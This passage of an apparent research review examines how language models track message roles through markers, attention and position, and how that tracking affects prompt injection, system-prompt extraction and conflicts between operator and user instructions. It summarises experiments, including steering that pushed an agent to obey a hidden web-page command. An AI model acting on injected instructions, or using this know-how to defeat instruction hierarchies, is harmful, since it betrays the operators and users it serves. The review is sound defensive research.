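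The gates made the model more resistant to prompt injection. They also improved the role probes' accuracy on tool output and lowered the user score of injected text. Changing only the routes information takes can therefore change both the apparent role of a text and how the model responds to it.

Reducing attention to tool output across all heads worked less well than the learned gates. When every head's relative attention to this untrusted text fell to about a quarter, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the model completed 61 percent of the users' tasks. With the learned gates, attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time, and the model completed about the same share of tasks. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. When only the gates on that minority were active, the model flagged 28 percent of injected instructions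 in an email test, compared with 11 percent with no gates.

These results don't show that poor attention to markers caused the original errors. The gates receive the true source of every token from outside, so they can add that information to the activations without the model having to infer it. Role readings would then improve whatever had caused the earlier confusion. The experiment also adjusts all three groups together and places BOS in the same group as the other template tokens, so it can't separate the effect of an attention sink from that of a marker later in the conversation.

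### What the closing tokens carry

A study of whether models can recognise their own messages gives stronger evidence for the role of the markers themselves. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied Qwen-Image) put the same text into an assistant, user or system message and asked models who wrote it. They found a few directions in each layer that distinguish a model's own messages from the user's. When they swapped the values along those directions, the models largely stopped saying that they had written their own messages.

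Li and colleagues limited the exchange to certain positions and found that Qwen3.8-27B and two gpt-oss models drew the distinction mainly from the tokens that close the message. Later positions get information from those tokens mainly through attention, so attention to closing markers probably helps these models identify their own text.

This doesn't make the closing tokens sinks, because the content of their vectors matters here, not how much attention they receive. They also come after the whole message, so they are a convenient place for a summary whatever their identity. The distinction is between the model and everyone else. Swapping the values of user and system messages hardly ever led a model to claim those messages as its own. Resisting prompt injection depends on telling a user from a tool, which this experiment did not test.

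### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have removed attention sinks at message markers and measured whether a model still identifies the speaker correctly. The experiment is feasible with current methods, but it would have to separate two possible functions of a marker, absorbing spare attention and passing on information about the speaker.

Blocking attention to a marker would remove the information a head takes from it and also increase the head's attention to other tokens. If the marker had a weight $a_m$ in some head, every other weight in that head would grow by a factor of $1/(1-a_m)$. For example, if the marker had half of the attention, the other weights would double. Any errors that followed might come from this extra mixing.

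A cleaner test would leave the attention weights alone and replace the marker's value vector $v_m$ with $\bar v_m$, its average over messages from all speakers. The head's output would then change by

$$a_m\,(\bar v_m - v_m).$$

If a marker's value vector is the same for every speaker, the speaker-specific part of its contribution is zero, however much attention the marker receives. If the vector differs between speakers, subtracting that part removes the marker's information about the speaker but leaves its effect as an attention sink intact. A second edit could insert the value vector from another speaker's marker to test whether the model then attributes the message to that speaker.

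| Edit | Marker only absorbs attention | Marker passes on the role | Model judges by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the values over speakers | no effect | more errors about the speaker | no effect |
| Insert another speaker's values | no effect | attribution moves to that speaker | no effect |
| Block attention to the marker | errors of many kinds | errors mainly about the speaker | little effect on attribution |

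The edits would have to cover role words and closing tokens as well as opening tokens, which come before the role word in Qwen's format. Neutral web text would be the best message content, since the style of a message could reveal its role without the markers. Two controls would be making the same edits at ordinary tokens with similar attention weights and asking the model about what the messages say.

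To test whether lapses of attention cause role confusion, researchers would need to increase attention to the markers rather than reduce it. They could find long conversations in which a model confuses speakers, raise its attention to the relevant markers to the level seen in short conversations, and repeat the same questions. If lapses are the cause, many of the errors should disappear. If the model has learned to rely on content or imitation markers, as the toy model did, extra attention to the real markers should help much less.

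## Why the place of an instruction changes whether it is followed

How a model uses a passage depends partly on where the passage appears in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, which made this well known, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the relevant one. Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with GPT-3.5 and Claude doing far worse when the relevant document was in the middle than when it was at either end.

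Researchers call such differences position bias. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this from position encoding, which is how attention represents word order. There are three possible explanations for how position bias affects instructions. The architecture may favour some positions before any training, attention sinks may keep a model's attention on the start of its input, or a model may learn that text in certain places should usually be followed.

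### How the causal mask favours early tokens

The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. In a single layer, none of the tokens that the last token can attend to has a built-in advantage. Early tokens gain an advantage when layers are stacked, because information can then travel through intermediate positions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse these routes in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*.

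Take a model with two layers and ten tokens. After the first layer, information from the first token can be at any of the ten positions, and from each of them it can reach the last token in the second layer. That makes ten routes. The fifth token has six, since its information can't move backwards. The tenth has only one, because its information has to stay where it is. In general, the number of routes from token $j$ to token $i$ through $H$ layers is

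$$\binom{H-1+i-j}{i-j}.$$

With a third layer, the first token has 55 routes to the last position and the tenth still has one.

Some routes carry more weight than others. In a ten-token sequence where every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token supplies 10 percent of the last token's content after one layer, 29 percent after two and 51 percent after three. The last token's own share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent.

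Wu and colleagues prove that in a model without a residual stream, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text contains, as long as the model's matrices stay within certain bounds. Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, as half of gpt-oss's layers do, slows this process but doesn't stop it.

They also connect the result to attention sinks. Gu and colleagues had found that the sink stays on the first token in the text even when later tokens can attend only to a recent window. When every token can attend to a whole group of opening tokens, all the tokens in that group become sinks. The theory identifies these same tokens, but it is based on attention weights and ignores value vectors, which are often tiny at a sink.

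### What favours recent tokens

Real models don't collapse onto the first token, largely because the residual stream preserves much of the last token's own content. If each layer in the two-layer example keeps half of the existing vector and takes the other half from attention, the first token supplies 12 percent of the last token's content, the fifth 7 percent, the ninth 6 percent and the tenth 30 percent. The influence is U-shaped, but the rise at the recent end is limited to the very last token.

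Position encoding can extend this benefit to other recent tokens. In a simple type called ALiBi, the attention score drops by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. Each layer then favours nearby tokens, while stacking layers favours distant ones. Wu and colleagues estimate that in a model with $t+1$ layers and no residual stream, a token $x$ positions back has an influence proportional to roughly

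$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

This peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. In a model with 31 layers, that is 285 positions for $m = 0.1$ and 46 for $m = 0.5$. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect, at least in the slowly rotating dimensions that the analysis covers.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the mask, the residual stream and position encoding in one theory and tested its predictions on 30 pairings of a pretrained model with a text collection. They measured how much each layer relies on attention relative to the residual stream, and used this to predict how strongly each input token should influence the next word. They then measured the actual influence by how much a small change to a token's vector alters the model's next-word prediction.

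To turn the predicted profile into the measured one, influence has to move by an average of only 9 percent of the text's length. Leaving out the residual stream raises that average to 62 percent. For models with ALiBi, the attention pattern behind the prediction used only the mask and the position encoding, with no information about the texts' content.

Chowdhury found the U-shape in a 24-layer version of Qwen2 with random initial weights. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction for a rotation to disturb. Training didn't remove the dip in the middle. The most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times as much afterwards.

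These results concern influence on a prediction, and neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim to have connected that influence to whether a model finds a fact or obeys an instruction. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the connection depends on the training data. They trained small networks to look up a label in a list. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks were more biased towards the beginning. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve only when the answers in the training lists were at the two ends.

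### Moving an instruction without rewording it

It is hard to test how an instruction's position affects whether a model follows it, because the instruction's source usually determines other properties too. A system message, for example, comes first, has its own role and is worded like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these properties by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

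The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that a model can't all follow. One instruction might require every field name to be in camelCase and another in snake_case. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to order three steps, or whether to refuse an action. The instructions come from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration, the user, a tool result, and a note saved in an earlier session. A program determines which instruction each reply followed.

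Laddha and colleagues collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning, giving 26 combinations of model and setting. The table gives the range for each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Outcome | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
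| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins among user, tool result and saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's or repository's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

By a keyword count, the models mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 3 percent of these replies to two-way conflicts.

### What a message boundary changes

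The first two rows of the table compare the user's line with the saved note, both in the user role. One layout puts them in the same message as the task, while the other gives each its own message, followed by the task in a third. Splitting the message lowers the first line's share by 20 to 61 percentage points, even though the wording, order and role stay the same. The later message wins in 16 of the 26 combinations. The models therefore respond strongly to message boundaries.

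The experiment doesn't show which part of the boundary matters. In Qwen's format, splitting a message adds a closing token, a line break, an opening token, the word "user" and another line break, and it also moves the task into a separate message. Replacing the reserved tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, as Zhan and colleagues did, could isolate the reserved tokens' effect. A layout that keeps the two lines together but gives the task its own message would show how much the task's position contributes.

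The boundary may matter because models learn from conversations that people often use a new message to change an earlier request, so giving the later message precedence would usually be correct. Two lines in one message have no such relationship. Another result from Laddha and colleagues fits this idea. Qwen 3 followed the later line 17 to 29 points less often when both lines came before the task than when the task came first or between them. They suggest that the model may read a line after the task as a correction to it.

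The first line has an advantage in system messages as well as user messages. When the system message contained conflicting instructions from the operator's policy and the repository's configuration, the one that came second was followed only 11 to 36 percent of the time.

### A policy in the system message

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should follow a policy in the system message wherever it appears. When the policy came first, the Qwen models usually followed the conflicting instruction instead. The gpt-oss models, which receive the policy in a developer message, followed it in most conflicts. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank these roles, which may explain the difference, but the two families also use different chat formats. These results exclude replies in which the model took no action. Counting all usable replies, gpt-oss-120b followed the early policy 51 percent of the time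 and gpt-oss-20b 35 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

Laddha and colleagues then tested the effect of the role directly. They sent the same policy first, either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with the same label. In tool-choice and file-writing tasks, every model in every setting followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points.

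The placement of tool descriptions may partly explain this drop, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the system role reduces an instruction's authority. All three chat formats put the descriptions of available tools in the system or developer turn, so the real policy appears beside them, while the labelled copy comes after them. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which offer no tools for the task itself. But the tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because tasks about ordering steps or refusing actions also come with tools, and there gpt-oss followed the policy 19 to 26 points more often when it was in the real developer message.

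The role also made a difference when the policy came after the competing line: gpt-oss followed the policy 88 percent of the time when it was a developer message and 54 to 63 percent of the time when it was labelled user text. Qwen 3 followed the policy 20 to 48 percentage points more often when it came last instead of first, but did so more than half the time in only 3 of 10 combinations. Developers can't rely on placing a policy last, because an injected instruction also benefits from a late position.

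In another test, Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the model to follow the one with the lower number. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model did so in 95 percent of the replies that obeyed either instruction, up from 76 percent with reasoning off. An explicit ranking can overcome much of the effect of order. But across all usable replies, no model followed even a two-level ranking 95 percent of the time.

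Most of the instructions in these tests are single lines in English, written by Claude Opus 5 agents, so the percentages may not carry over to long system prompts. When Laddha and colleagues placed instructions from 50 scenarios inside realistic text, an early policy did 15 to 30 points worse in gpt-oss. In the Qwen models, it sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

### How fine-tuning can teach position instead of role

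A model may also learn to use position as a substitute for role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in fine-tuning in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They first examined a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to rank instructions by role. The system message set restrictions, and an added sentence was meant to lift them. That sentence has authority only when it comes from the system, so a model that tracks roles should respond differently when it comes from the user.

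The original model refused 74 percent of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 100 percent when it was in the user's message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.2 and 99.8 percent. Training made the model refuse more often but distinguish less between the two sources.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as material to process or as a request. For example, the system message is an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. The training changed only the query and key matrices, so it could change where heads attend but not what they pass on.

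The model's performance improved on attacks unlike anything in its training, but partly for the wrong reason. It had learned to treat certain types of task as instructions whichever message they appeared in, so its output stayed largely the same when the researchers exchanged the contents of the system and user messages. Adding examples with exchanged contents to the training data corrected much of this problem. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 33 to 96 percent on one test set and from 33 to 72 percent on another.

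The retrained model had a different weakness. It was much more likely to obey the user's text instead of the main instruction if general advice, such as a reminder to be truthful, came before that instruction in the system message. In one test, adding the first piece of advice there cut the model's success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent. The same advice did much less harm when it came after the main instruction.

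Wang and colleagues suspected that the model treated only the text nearest the beginning as privileged. Because the inserted sentences also added meaning, the researchers tested the effect of distance in two cleaner ways. In one test, they inserted nearly empty tokens before the main instruction. In the other, they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers the model uses to encode distance, as though the main instruction were further from the start. In both cases, the model followed the main instruction less as the distance grew.

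### Gaps in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues used these position numbers as a remedy. Normally, if a system message ends at position 8, the user's message starts at position 9. Their method adds a fixed gap $d$, so with a gap of 512 the user's message starts at position 521. Numbering continues as usual within each message, so with rotary encoding, tokens in the same message stay the same distance apart, while tokens in different messages are much farther apart. The model then needs fine-tuning with the gap in place.

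The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted after fine-tuning on the original 2,300 examples. Llama had a gap of 512 and Gemma-2-9B a gap of 256. "Markers" means the researchers also trained the vectors of the tokens around the role name. The attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust. Hijacking attacks are meant to make the model grant access without the password, and extraction attacks to make it reveal its system message.

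| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, markers | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, markers | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90 | 93 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf, ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped most against extraction, while training the markers' vectors had little effect. Even with the gap, both models still failed at least half of the hijacking attacks. When Wang and colleagues used the data with swapped contents, the gap also reduced the harm from text inserted before the main instruction. The gap did little harm in ordinary use. On harmless password checks, Llama's accuracy was 96 to 97 percent with the gap and 98 percent without it.

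The gap in position numbers gives the model a clearer signal that agrees with the role, though it doesn't train the model to use the role markers. Users can't imitate the signal by typing, because the serving software assigns the numbers. The experiments cover only one system message followed by one user message. In an agent's conversation, where users, tools and the model alternate, a gap would show that the source had changed but not which source came next.

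### The system score falls with position

Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence on position inside gpt-oss-20b, using the role probes described earlier. They removed all markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the messages, and inserted a correctly marked system message at token 100. If markers determined the role, the system score should have jumped there.

Unmarked text at the beginning had a system score near 100 percent, and the score fell almost steadily with position. The real system message at token 100 scored about 5 percent, roughly the same as the unmarked text just before it. The score also fell quickly when the system message was at the start. The probes couldn't have learned this pattern from their own training data, because text under every role's markers occupied the same positions there.

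Ye and colleagues conclude that position and markers affect the same internal direction, position more strongly. The score may also matter for behaviour, since the ratio of the system score to the user score helped predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 prompts where the two conflicted. The ratio ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for prompt length.

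The result is less informative about developers' policies than it seems, because gpt-oss's format puts those policies in the developer message. The system message contains fixed details such as the model's identity and the date. It normally comes first, so gpt-oss may have learned little about what its markers mean elsewhere. Laddha and colleagues' tests with a late developer message suggest that other markers keep some of their effect on behaviour later in the input.

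### Which explanation fits best

The causal mask and the residual stream can explain why some positions have more influence than others in an untrained model, but they explain much less about which of two conflicting instructions a trained model follows. Putting the two instructions in separate Qwen messages instead of one adds only about five tokens between them and keeps their order. The routes information can take and the distances it travels are almost the same, yet the split often changes which instruction the model follows. Qwen 3 and gpt-oss both have a causal mask and rotary encoding, but only one of them usually follows an early policy when a later instruction conflicts with it.

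Wang and colleagues altered the position numbers, which helps separate the effect of the mask from that of the position encoding. The change doesn't affect which tokens can attend to which, so the number of routes stays the same. The model's behaviour still changes, so the position encoding must carry the signal it responds to. Training also shapes the response, because the same distance could make one model more likely to follow an instruction and another less likely.

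Sinks at the first token also don't easily explain why a model would favor one later line over another. Both lines come after the sink, so changing the sink's share of a head's attention, as ZeroTuning does, leaves the ratio of attention between them the same. But if the first token's share shrinks further into the text, the amount a head copies from that token could still indicate how far a position is from the start.

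Wang and colleagues guess that something like this underlies their model's preference for early text, since pretraining makes models good at marking the first tokens but gives them little training on role markers. They didn't test this, but one could repeat their fine-tuning on two matched models, one with gates and one without, as suggested earlier for role confusion, and see whether the preference weakens along with the sink.

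Learned shortcuts explain more of the evidence, including the differences between model families and the effect of the task's position. The strongest support comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues added training examples with filler before the main instruction. The model then relied less on closeness to the beginning, although its architecture was the same. Still, training could produce almost any preference, so this explanation could fit almost any result. For the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, nobody has varied the order of messages in training, so the idea that they learned a convention about later messages remains a plausible guess.

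## Whether the internal record of who is speaking is used

A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues' role probes predict which attacks will succeed, but the style of the text could separately affect both the probe's reading and whether the model complies. Mogford compares such a probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill, though cooling the thermometer won't cure them. To find out whether a model uses its internal record of who is speaking, researchers have to change that record without changing the text.

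### A replication without a verdict

Mogford reproduced the main effects of imitated reasoning on gpt-oss-20b, then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction. Each of the 16 harmful requests appeared twice, once with an imitation of the model's reasoning and once with the reworded version.

Steering changed the reasoning score but hardly changed the model's behaviour. With both versions scoring about 93 percent, attacks succeeded 75 percent of the time with the imitation and 25 percent with the reworded text. This would suggest that the model does not use what the score measures, provided steering can change its decisions at all. As a positive control, Mogford built a direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused. Steering the reworded attacks towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25 to 19 percent, and steering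 the imitations towards refusal lowered theirs from 75 to 62 percent. With 16 requests, these are changes of one and two cases. Since steering barely worked even along a direction built to change the model's decisions, its failure along the reasoning direction is weak evidence that the model ignores what the score measures.

Activation patching had a larger effect. When Mogford copied the reworded text's activations into the run with the imitation, success fell from 75 to 25 percent. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford also copied only the part of the difference that lies along the probe's role directions. About 95 percent of the difference lies elsewhere, so this part was too small to have an effect until Mogford amplified it. Even then, it worked no better than an equally amplified random change. With so few requests, the experiment could have detected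 only a large gap between the two.

These patches all tested whether a change could stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, but many kinds of damage can stop an attack. Turning a refusal into compliance is usually harder to do by accident, so an intervention that does this more often than a random change would be better evidence that the role reading matters.

### Declarations as an instrument

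In a comment on Mogford's post, Charles Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure the role feature but are not the vector the model acts on. Ye and colleagues initially got good steering results, but these "weren't robust". Ye argued that their causal claim is about role confusion itself and doesn't depend on steering. The claim rests on the experiment that kept the injected command fixed and changed only the text around it, including any statement of who sent it.

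The argument uses instrumental variables, a method from economics for estimating the effect of something that researchers can't control directly. Let $Z$ be 1 if a declaration attributes the command to the user and 0 if it attributes it to a tool. Let $X$ be how user-like the command seems to the model, and $Y$ whether the model complies. In the simplest case,

$$X = \pi Z + u, \qquad Y = \beta X + \delta Z + v,$$

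where $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else. The effect of interest is $\beta$. Dividing the difference in compliance between the two declarations by the difference in perceived role gives

$$\beta + \frac{\delta}{\pi}.$$

This equals $\beta$ only if $\delta$ is zero, that is, only if declarations affect compliance solely through perceived role. If perceived role had no effect, a direct effect of the declaration would still produce a positive result.

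Ye defends this assumption by arguing that any alternative cause would have to vary with the real markers when the text stays the same, respond to declarations, and influence compliance. Ye concludes that anything realistic that meets all three conditions is either role identity or a component of it.

A signal meaning "this is an instruction to carry out", which the user score may partly reflect, seems to meet them too. Yet a model could have this signal while also correctly representing that the text came from a tool. Zhan and colleagues' experiments support this possibility, because reserved tokens in two models strengthened a forged message by about the same amount whether it was presented as coming from the system or the user. If this signal counts as a component of role, the finding no longer shows that the model is mistaken about who is speaking.

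Declarations might also work through their meaning. A person may do what the boss asks in a quoted email without mistaking the email's sender for the boss. Some declarations may also resemble attacks that the model was trained to refuse, which would lower compliance whatever role the model assigns to the text.

The existing data allow a partial check of whether declarations act only through perceived role. If they do, two declarations with the same user score should succeed equally often, whatever source they name. Ye and colleagues' regression held the claimed source fixed and showed that the score predicts success, so it didn't test this. A difference in success rates wouldn't prove that declarations also act in another way, though, because the score measures perceived role imperfectly and the declaration could predict the part that the score misses.

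### Steering towards the user role

In July 2026, a separate group of researchers intervened directly on the activations. They gave a gpt-oss-20b agent a web page to summarise, with an unauthorised command hidden in it. One version of the page included a plain-text statement that the command came from the user, and the other included a statement that it came from a tool. For each version, the researchers averaged the layer 11 activations at the command's own tokens. They subtracted the tool average from the user average and added the resulting vector, at various strengths, to commands declared to come from a tool.

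Compliance rose steadily with the strength of the vector, from near 0 to nearly 80 percent. Subtracting the vector from commands with a user declaration reduced compliance to nearly 0. The reading from a role probe at layer 14 also shifted in the expected direction, and random vectors had less effect on compliance. Unlike Mogford's patches, this intervention made the model do something it would otherwise not have done.

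The experiment also shows that the declaration has its effect through the activations at the command. The steered page still contained the declaration that the command came from a tool, and the model could still attend to it, but changing those activations was enough to override it. This would not happen if a later layer simply looked up the declaration.

The samples were small, with 50 trials at each strength and 20 for the random vectors. If 40 of 50 attempts succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent, so the exact rate is uncertain, but sampling error would not explain a rise from near zero. A more serious limitation is that the vector came from the same kind of declarations the researchers tested it on, so it contains everything a declaration changes at the command's tokens, including any signal that the text is an instruction to carry out. The experiment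 supports the view that the state of these tokens causes compliance, but does not establish that the relevant part of that state represents the speaker.

Two changes would make the test more specific. Researchers could build the vector from neutral web text inside real user and tool markers, as Ye and colleagues did for their probes, and apply it to an injected command. They could also ask the steered model who wrote the command. The answer should change along with compliance if the vector changes the perceived speaker, but it should still be the tool if the vector only makes the model more likely to act.

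The result covers one model and doesn't address imitated reasoning, which Mogford tested. Some correlational evidence comes from other models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* used a role probe to score how much injected text and harmless text resembled a system message. In a Qwen3.6 model, a successful attack scored higher than a harmless input 82 percent of the time, but a failed attack did so only 63 percent of the time. In a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 80 and 76 percent.

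### Readable early, usable late

Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the information, because the model may use it along another direction or in another layer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) describes such a case for syntax, in which adding the probe's direction had no effect because the model's output stage reads from a different direction. In instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers later than the probe did.

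Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar gap for prompt injection in five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80 percent accuracy in every layer. They then replaced the activations at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. For attacks in the user's own message, this had little effect in the first half of the network but reversed compliance in about nine out of ten cases at layer 24 of 36. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it reversed at most 43 percent of cases, and a random vector of the same size worked equally well, as in Mogford's patching test.

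*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish an instruction from data when the words are the same. A user message either asked the model to execute a command or presented the command as a note to summarise. The researchers also varied whether the command was in quotation marks, and reversed the association of quotation marks with instructions or data between training and testing. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe still ranked an instruction above a piece of data 92 percent of the time. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

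They then ran Qwen on 100 pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied a single coordinate between the runs. If $h$ is the activation in the calculation run, $h^D$ the one in the weather run and $d$ a role direction of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \bigl(d \cdot (h^D - h)\bigr)\, d .$$

Copying the role coordinate between layers 18 and 22 switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of pairs. Copying everything else switched it in only 4 to 7 percent. Between layers 8 and 16, copying the coordinate never switched the choice, even though the role was already readable there.

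The coordinate clearly influences what the model does, but it probably doesn't represent role alone. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user, so if the coordinate recorded only role, copying it should have changed nothing. In late layers, the direction may instead reflect the action the model is about to take, since executing a command and summarising a note lead to different replies. This would fit *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which found that effective steering vectors come from states in which a model is about to produce a behaviour, and that the behaviour appearing in the text isn't enough.

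### Predicting which side will win

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions. Its benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, and a program determines which one each reply followed. When only one instruction was present, all eight models followed it at least 94 percent of the time. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system instruction ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

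To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers also put both demands in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first instead of the second. Moving the first demand to the system message raised that rate by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 points in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed the user, but the exceptions could be predicted from its activations. A linear probe at the last token before the reply predicted which side would win with 97 percent accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50. A classifier given only which demands were in conflict, how the messages were worded and which side made which demand reached 80 percent. The activations therefore contain more information about the outcome than these surface features do. But they need not contain a record of who is speaking,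 since any choice the model has already made must show at this last token, as with refusals.

The researchers then steered Llama on four of the conflicts. The table counts only coherent replies, because strong steering can make a model repeat itself endlessly.

| Direction added to the activations | Replies that followed the system |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Probe for a single conflict | 11–26% |
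| Average of the four single-conflict probes, same strength | 40% |
| The same average at its best strength | 53% |
| Direction that best separates the outcomes | 16% |

The direction that predicted best was almost useless for steering. This can happen when most of a probe's length serves to cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $s+n$ and $n/10$, where $s$ is the side the model favours and $n$ is unrelated noise. A probe can recover $s$ exactly by subtracting ten times the second number from the first. Its direction, scaled to length one, is about $(0.1, -0.99)$. If the next layer uses only the first number, a step of length one along this direction moves that number by just 0.1, while a step along $(1, 0)$ moves it by 1.

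Steering worked for most of the eight combinations of conflict and side, but two barely responded. What the successful vector represents is also unclear. The system message always comes first in these conflicts, so the vector might make the model prefer whichever demand comes first, rather than the system's demand as such. Adding the vector when both demands are in the user's message would help separate the two explanations.

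Earlier work on steering raises a similar doubt. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that models encode conflicts early, and that conflicts between system and user occupy different directions from conflicts involving social cues such as majority opinion. But the steering vectors it tested shifted outputs "in a role-agnostic way". A vector can thus change which instructions a model follows without changing the model's record of who gave them.

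### How models recognise their own words

The evidence that models use an internal record of who is speaking is better when the speaker is the model itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but forced the answer to be a random word. When asked whether the word had been intentional, the models usually called it an accident.

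Lindsey next added a vector for the forced word's concept to the activations at the earlier sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional much more often, sometimes inventing a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depends on its state before the word appeared, and that state seems to record what it was going to say. Lindsey stresses that introspective abilities of this kind are highly unreliable in current models.

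Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less explicit form of self-recognition. They had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference.

Training changed how much this effect depends on markers. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, and only when the text was in the assistant role. After further training on preferences between replies, it also appeared in the user role and without any template, so the model had evidently learned to recognise its own text without the assistant marker.

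Only some of the signals that Asvin G. and Lindsey could read had an effect. They changed the model's certainty by steering along directions that track how unexpected the latest token was, but steering along directions that track the model's certainty on its own text had little effect.

They also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After the model had answered a request to pick any food, they replaced the stored keys and values at the user's message with those from a request about one particular dish. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. The replacement caused this error in all eight subject areas for at least one timing, and the reverse edit suppressed correct reports in all five areas they tested. The model apparently compares its answer with a plan stored at the user's tokens. The surprise and certainty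 directions contributed nothing to this judgement, so the explicit report and the implicit recognition use different mechanisms.

A model may notice that words aren't its own and still act as if they were. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the assistant's side of a conversation that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as which kind of video game it favours. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. But in 32 to 40 percent of trials, it either noticed the insertion and went along with it, or returned to its own preference without noticing the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their own view. In some conversations,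 models also used hidden formatting tags as a clue, so part of this recognition relies on cues as superficial as those behind role confusion.

A record of which words the model wrote could help it reject text that imitates its reasoning, but wouldn't help it tell a user from a tool. None of these experiments test that second ability.

### What a robust record would require

A robust record of the speaker would identify the true source of a message even when the style, position or marker text changed, and the model would rely on it.

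If the internal record of who is speaking doesn't depend on style, it should still label a tool result as "tool" when the text sounds like a user. The reading from Ye and colleagues' probes fails this test, though a different direction in the model's activations might pass.

The same reading should work at the beginning of a conversation and fifty messages later. The system score in gpt-oss-20b fell as text moved further from the start. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that probes trained at the end of the system message were near chance at other positions in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. However, those probes predicted the winning side, which the model may not yet have settled at that point. A related problem for interventions is that Yu and colleagues found that directions that reduced attacks from one kind of source transferred poorly to others.

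For role markers, the internal record of who is speaking should change when the software changes the real role and stay the same when a message only contains an imitation marker. An experiment would need to test both conditions, because a record that never changed would pass the second test.

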